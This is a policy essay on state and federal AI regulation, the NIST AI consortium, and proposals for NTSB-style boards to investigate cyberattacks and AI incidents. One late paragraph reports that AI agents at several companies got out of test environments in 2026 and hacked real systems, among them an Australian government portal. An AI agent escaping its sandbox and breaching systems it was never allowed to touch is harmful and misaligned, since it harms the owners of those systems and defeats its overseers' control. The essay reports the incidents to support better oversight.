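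That comparison fits only some AI laws. A building stays in one state, and so does a job in Chicago, so Illinois can regulate hiring there without changing much in Indiana. But if one large state regulated how AI models answer medical questions, developers might change them for everyone, in a domestic version of the Brussels effect. The critics' best argument is that people in the other 49 states would then live under a rule made by officials they can't vote out. *The Federalist's Dilemma* accepts that states usually make good laboratories but argues that AI is interstate by nature. It proposes a national moratorium. In testimony to a House committee in September 2025, Frazier also addressed state AI rules that reach beyond state borders.

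Disclosure laws are easier to defend because a developer can publish one safety plan that satisfies California, New York and Illinois, and people everywhere can read it. States have recently shifted toward such laws, which makes the critics' argument weaker in practice than in principle. In *Patchwork or Consensus*, Hayden (2026) goes further and argues that state AI policies show broad agreement about what Americans want. But if the laws are mostly alike, there is less to learn from comparing them, which is a problem for defenders of state laws who also praise experimentation.

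The 2023 cybersecurity article describes a useful precedent in data breach laws. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring organizations to tell people about data breaches, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state to follow. Good ideas can evidently spread without Congress, but it took sixteen years and the laws still differ. Colorado gave companies thirty days to notify people and Connecticut ninety, while some states required no notice if harm was unlikely. The article doesn't measure whether the laws reduced harm, so it shows that states copied one another but not necessarily that they learned from one another.

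The history better supports the other main defense of state laws, that they guard against federal failure. If Congress had barred state breach laws in 2002 and then passed nothing itself, companies in most industries could have kept quiet about breaches. The 2025 moratorium carried the same risk for AI, because it would have stopped the states without adding federal rules. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who led the opposition to the moratorium, objecting that it could let big technology companies continue to exploit children. Critics can reasonably reply that this is an argument against a moratorium without federal rules, and that a good federal law would make state laws less necessary as a backup.

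As a compromise, Congress could apply Shackelford's "common floor" for cybersecurity to AI by setting minimum duties and letting states add to them. That would keep state law as a backup, but the strictest state could still end up setting the rules for a model used everywhere, which is the critics' best argument. A federal ceiling would solve that problem but remove much of the backup. Congress could also regulate how companies build models and leave states to regulate how people use them, although a rule about use can still force a developer to change the model.

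## What have they done with policymakers, and what came of it?

Shackelford, Raymond and Samtani gained a formal role in federal AI policy in early 2024 through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, but no public record shows what they did there. Shackelford's policy work on cybersecurity is better documented. He argued that the government should investigate major cyberattacks the way it investigates plane crashes. The federal government tried a weaker version of that idea in 2021, which led to a review board, but removed all of the board's members in 2025.

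### The NIST consortium

NIST (2024) listed Indiana University as a member of the consortium that February, when the consortium started work on guidelines and standards for measuring AI. The Kelley School of Business described what the three professors would do there, but no guideline or report traceable to any of them has been found.

That is weak evidence about their effort, because outsiders can't tell what the consortium as a whole did. When the consortium resurfaced in 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST had not published any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The consortium had grown to about 280 organizations, so it would be hard to credit even a published standard to three people at one of them.

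In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute, which the consortium was named after, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. The consortium continued, and on May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on innovation, adoption and promoting American AI. Some of the older safety work remains, including a task group on chemical and biological security. But NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that activities would "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped.

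Indiana University was still a member of the consortium in October 2026. NIST's member list names organizations, not people, so it is unclear whether Shackelford, Raymond and Samtani still represent the university. If they do, the publicity rule for members allows them to describe the consortium only in a paragraph that NIST wrote, and they are supposed to send op-eds to NIST for clearance. The rule seems to cover statements about the consortium, not AI policy in general. Still, it is awkward for academics who often reach the public through op-eds, and it will make their contribution even harder to trace.

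### Indiana's cybersecurity survey

The program's work with Indiana's government includes a survey, *State of Hoosier Cybersecurity 2020*. Shackelford presented some of its results in 2021 without giving the sample size. The survey is probably the one of 197 organizations that he reports in his 2023 article on reasonable cybersecurity.

About 19% of the organizations said they had experienced a successful cyber incident in the past three years, 67% said they had not, and 14% didn't answer. Organizations in critical infrastructure, such as energy and health care, were less likely to report one than the others (13% compared with 28%). They were only slightly more likely to have taken preventive steps (94% compared with 88%), so the gap doesn't necessarily mean they protect themselves better. As with the small organizations in the 2023 article, unnoticed attacks may explain part of the gap,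 but confirming that would require investigating individual organizations, which a survey doesn't do.

### An NTSB for cyberattacks

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates why individual planes crash and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. Shackelford proposed a cybersecurity equivalent in a February 2018 op-ed for The Conversation, which Route Fifty republished as *How airplane crash investigations can improve cybersecurity* (2018). He made the argument at greater length with Austin Brady, then a law student at Indiana University.

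Shackelford and Brady (2018), in *Is It Time for a National Cybersecurity Safety Board?*, begin with the history of aviation. Under a 1926 law, the Commerce Department both regulated flying and investigated crashes, so its investigators might have to blame their own department. This arrangement came under harsh scrutiny after crashes killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931 and Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, and Congress gave investigations to a separate board in 1938. The National Transportation Safety Board was created in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1974. Shackelford and Brady conclude that investigators must be independent of the agencies they might have to criticize.

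They would also copy the NTSB's practice of keeping fact-finding separate from questions of legal liability and bringing in the companies involved for their technical knowledge. They want investigators to look beyond the technical fault, as the board that studied the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia did. That board traced the physical cause to a piece of foam that struck the wing, but it put as much weight on NASA's culture. They draw a parallel to Equifax, the credit bureau, which had been warned about the vulnerability that hackers used against it in 2017.

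The proposal is least convincing on who would run the board. Shackelford and Brady show why independence matters, but then suggest that coalitions of companies could run the board and that insurers could help pay. This fits the polycentric outlook, and in the op-ed Shackelford imagines a global network of such boards built from the bottom up. But a board run by software companies would have much the same conflict of interest as the Commerce Department had in 1926.

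Insurers have a better motive, since they want to know which precautions work. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* describes a 2021 workshop where more than 70 experts discussed the whole idea. It notes that people have hoped for over two decades that insurers would supply these lessons, but they haven't. Shackelford and Brady think the board would need a package of incentives and requirements from Congress to reach its full promise, and they called its creation "politically unlikely in the near term."

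### How an inquiry would run

Shackelford returned to the subject in 2021 with Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. They spoke for CSIAC, a cybersecurity information center sponsored by a Defense Department agency. Their slides, *The Case for a National Cybersecurity Safety Board*, explain the NTSB's procedure in enough detail to show how a cyber version might work.

If hackers used a contractor's stolen password to shut down a hospital chain's computers for a week, the board would first decide whether the attack was serious enough to investigate. An attack on hospitals probably would be. The board would then send a team. The NTSB sends three to twelve specialists, according to *The Next Step in Federal Cybersecurity?* (Beyer, Birnbaum and Zech, 2018), a University of Washington review of such proposals. The hospital chain, the contractor and the maker of the login software would join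 as parties and supply records and engineers. Together they might find that the hospital had switched off a second login check because it kept locking doctors out.

Only the board, not the parties, would analyze the attack and decide why it succeeded. It might recommend that the software maker fix the lockouts and that a health regulator require the second check. The recommendations would not be binding, although according to Hart's slides, about 80% of NTSB recommendations are carried out.

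In aviation, the facts are public, but courts don't admit the NTSB's report as evidence, and lawyers can question its investigators only once and only about the facts. Under the same rules, a patient could still sue the hospital but would have to prove negligence without the board's conclusions.

### Where the comparison with plane crashes breaks down

After a cyberattack, a hospital controls its own computer records and might erase them while restoring its systems, whereas an airline can't hide a crash. Shackelford and Brady would offer companies legal protection for taking part and make investigations mandatory for serious breaches. They expect cyber inquiries to be faster than the NTSB's, which can take a year or more, because nobody has to collect and reassemble wreckage. This seems optimistic, since the records may be spread among several companies, each with its own lawyers. In August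 2021, in Tanium's *Why We're Still Debating an NTSB for Cyberattacks*, Shackelford acknowledged that companies were reluctant to share proprietary information and that privacy advocates worried about personal data.

Secrecy may be a bigger problem. According to Hart's slides, transport accidents are almost always inadvertent, while cyberattacks are intentional, and a public account of how an attack succeeded could help the next attacker. When the NTSB finds evidence of a crime, it asks the FBI to lead and the transparency ends. A cyber board would usually be in that situation. Hart, who used to chair the NTSB, concluded only that some of its processes "may be transferable."

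Secrecy also makes the liability problem worse. Keeping the board's conclusions out of court encourages companies to be candid, and injured people lose little if they can still read the facts. If the facts are secret too, injured people lose much more, and the arrangement starts to resemble a safe harbor that companies haven't earned.

Beyer and colleagues report that the NTSB investigates about 2,500 incidents a year with around 400 employees, while Microsoft has described up to a million cyberattacks a day. Hart suggests fully investigating rare events that surprise even the experts and studying trends in common ones. That rule is sensible, but it still requires skilled people, and Starks (2026) reports in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that about 1,000 workers have left CISA, the federal government's main civilian cybersecurity agency.

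Some senior industry figures at the Belfer Center workshop doubted that a board was needed, because experts already know what causes major incidents. Another participant, who had been an expert witness in litigation over one of five incidents analyzed in a peer-reviewed paper, answered that the paper was wrong and the true facts weren't public. If even researchers who study breaches can get the causes wrong, companies are probably learning some of the wrong lessons. This is a stronger argument for a board than the comparison with aviation.

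### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after the Russian hacking campaign known as SolarWinds. Shackelford's slides contain a short history of the idea, with his 2018 article and a 2019 Wall Street Journal op-ed listed just before the order. The Belfer Center starts its own history with a 1991 National Research Council report, lists more than a dozen contributions by other people, and credits SolarWinds with reviving interest. Shackelford helped keep the idea under discussion, but no evidence was found that the White House relied on his work.

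The board was also much weaker than an NTSB. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its members included both government officials and people from industry. It had no subpoena power, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it a case, according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*.

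The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews after its first members joined in February 2022. In *Let's Start Treating Cybersecurity Like It Matters*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that the board never investigated SolarWinds, though it was supposed to, and that its recommendations were simplistic. For example, after reviewing a flaw in a widely used program called Log4j, it told companies to install software fixes faster. His criticism is less fair to the third review, from April 2024, which suggests that the board could criticize a powerful company, at least one that cooperated. That review blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft for a breach of senior US officials' email.

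In February 2024, Hamin, Herr and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed writing the board into law, partly to help it withstand political pressure. Congress hadn't done so by January 2025, when DHS dismissed all the members, citing costs. The members were midway through reviewing Salt Typhoon, a China-linked hacking campaign against US phone companies. The seats were still empty in late November 2026.

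Shackelford had already seen an executive order take the place of a law. BizTech's *A National Body to Protect Critical Infrastructure Is Overdue* (2021) reports that at the Black Hat security conference in August 2021, he recalled a 2012 bill that would have let DHS set cybersecurity benchmarks, with a safe harbor for companies that met them. He said the bill's death in a filibuster was the main reason the country got the voluntary NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The framework has lasted because companies can use it whoever is president, whereas a new administration can dismiss a board's members. The old board's fate supports what Shackelford and Brady wrote about independence, but not their suggestion that industry could run such a board. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, complained in 2025 that the old board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

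### Investigating AI incidents

Shackelford's op-ed, his article with Brady and the 2021 slides do not mention AI. Other people have developed the idea of investigating AI failures.

CSET, a Georgetown University research center, called in 2024 for an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. Companies would have to report incidents, because voluntary reporting in health care had missed some, and the agency would also use voluntary reports and reports from the public. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine industries and found that few systems try both to learn from failures and to punish them. People who fear a fine are less likely to report a mistake, so Wei and Heim suggest each goal may need its own system.

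In 2026 Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, proposed a procedure for investigating AI failures in Utah, which exempts some AI companies from certain rules while regulators watch how their products perform. Officials, developers and outside experts would investigate together, and companies in the scheme would pledge to publish the findings, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. This would partly solve the evidence problem, because the state can ask for cooperation in return for the exemption, but it wouldn't cover companies that stay out of the scheme.

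The idea became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies got out of test environments and hacked real systems. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal in June. The company learned of it in August, and Australia's prime minister said it didn't notify him until September 10, through a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In some ways, such cases suit an NTSB-style inquiry better than ordinary hacking does. If nobody intended the breach, there may be no criminal to catch, and the company has its own reasons to prevent another breach. But the company holds nearly all the evidence, and publishing the method could still help attackers.

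Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the bill that Johnson describes in September 2026. It would create an independent five-member board with subpoena power to investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The board could also study near misses, but it would not assign fault. Its design closely follows the NTSB's, so its resemblance to Shackelford and Brady's proposal doesn't show that Markey used their work. The bill is narrower than CSET's plan and probably wouldn't cover an AI hiring tool that discriminated against applicants.

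In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a similar board inside CISA. Bipartisan support may give it a better chance, but its investigators would work inside an agency they might need to criticize, an arrangement Congress ended for the NTSB in 1974. Both bills will expire unless Congress passes them by January 3, 2027.
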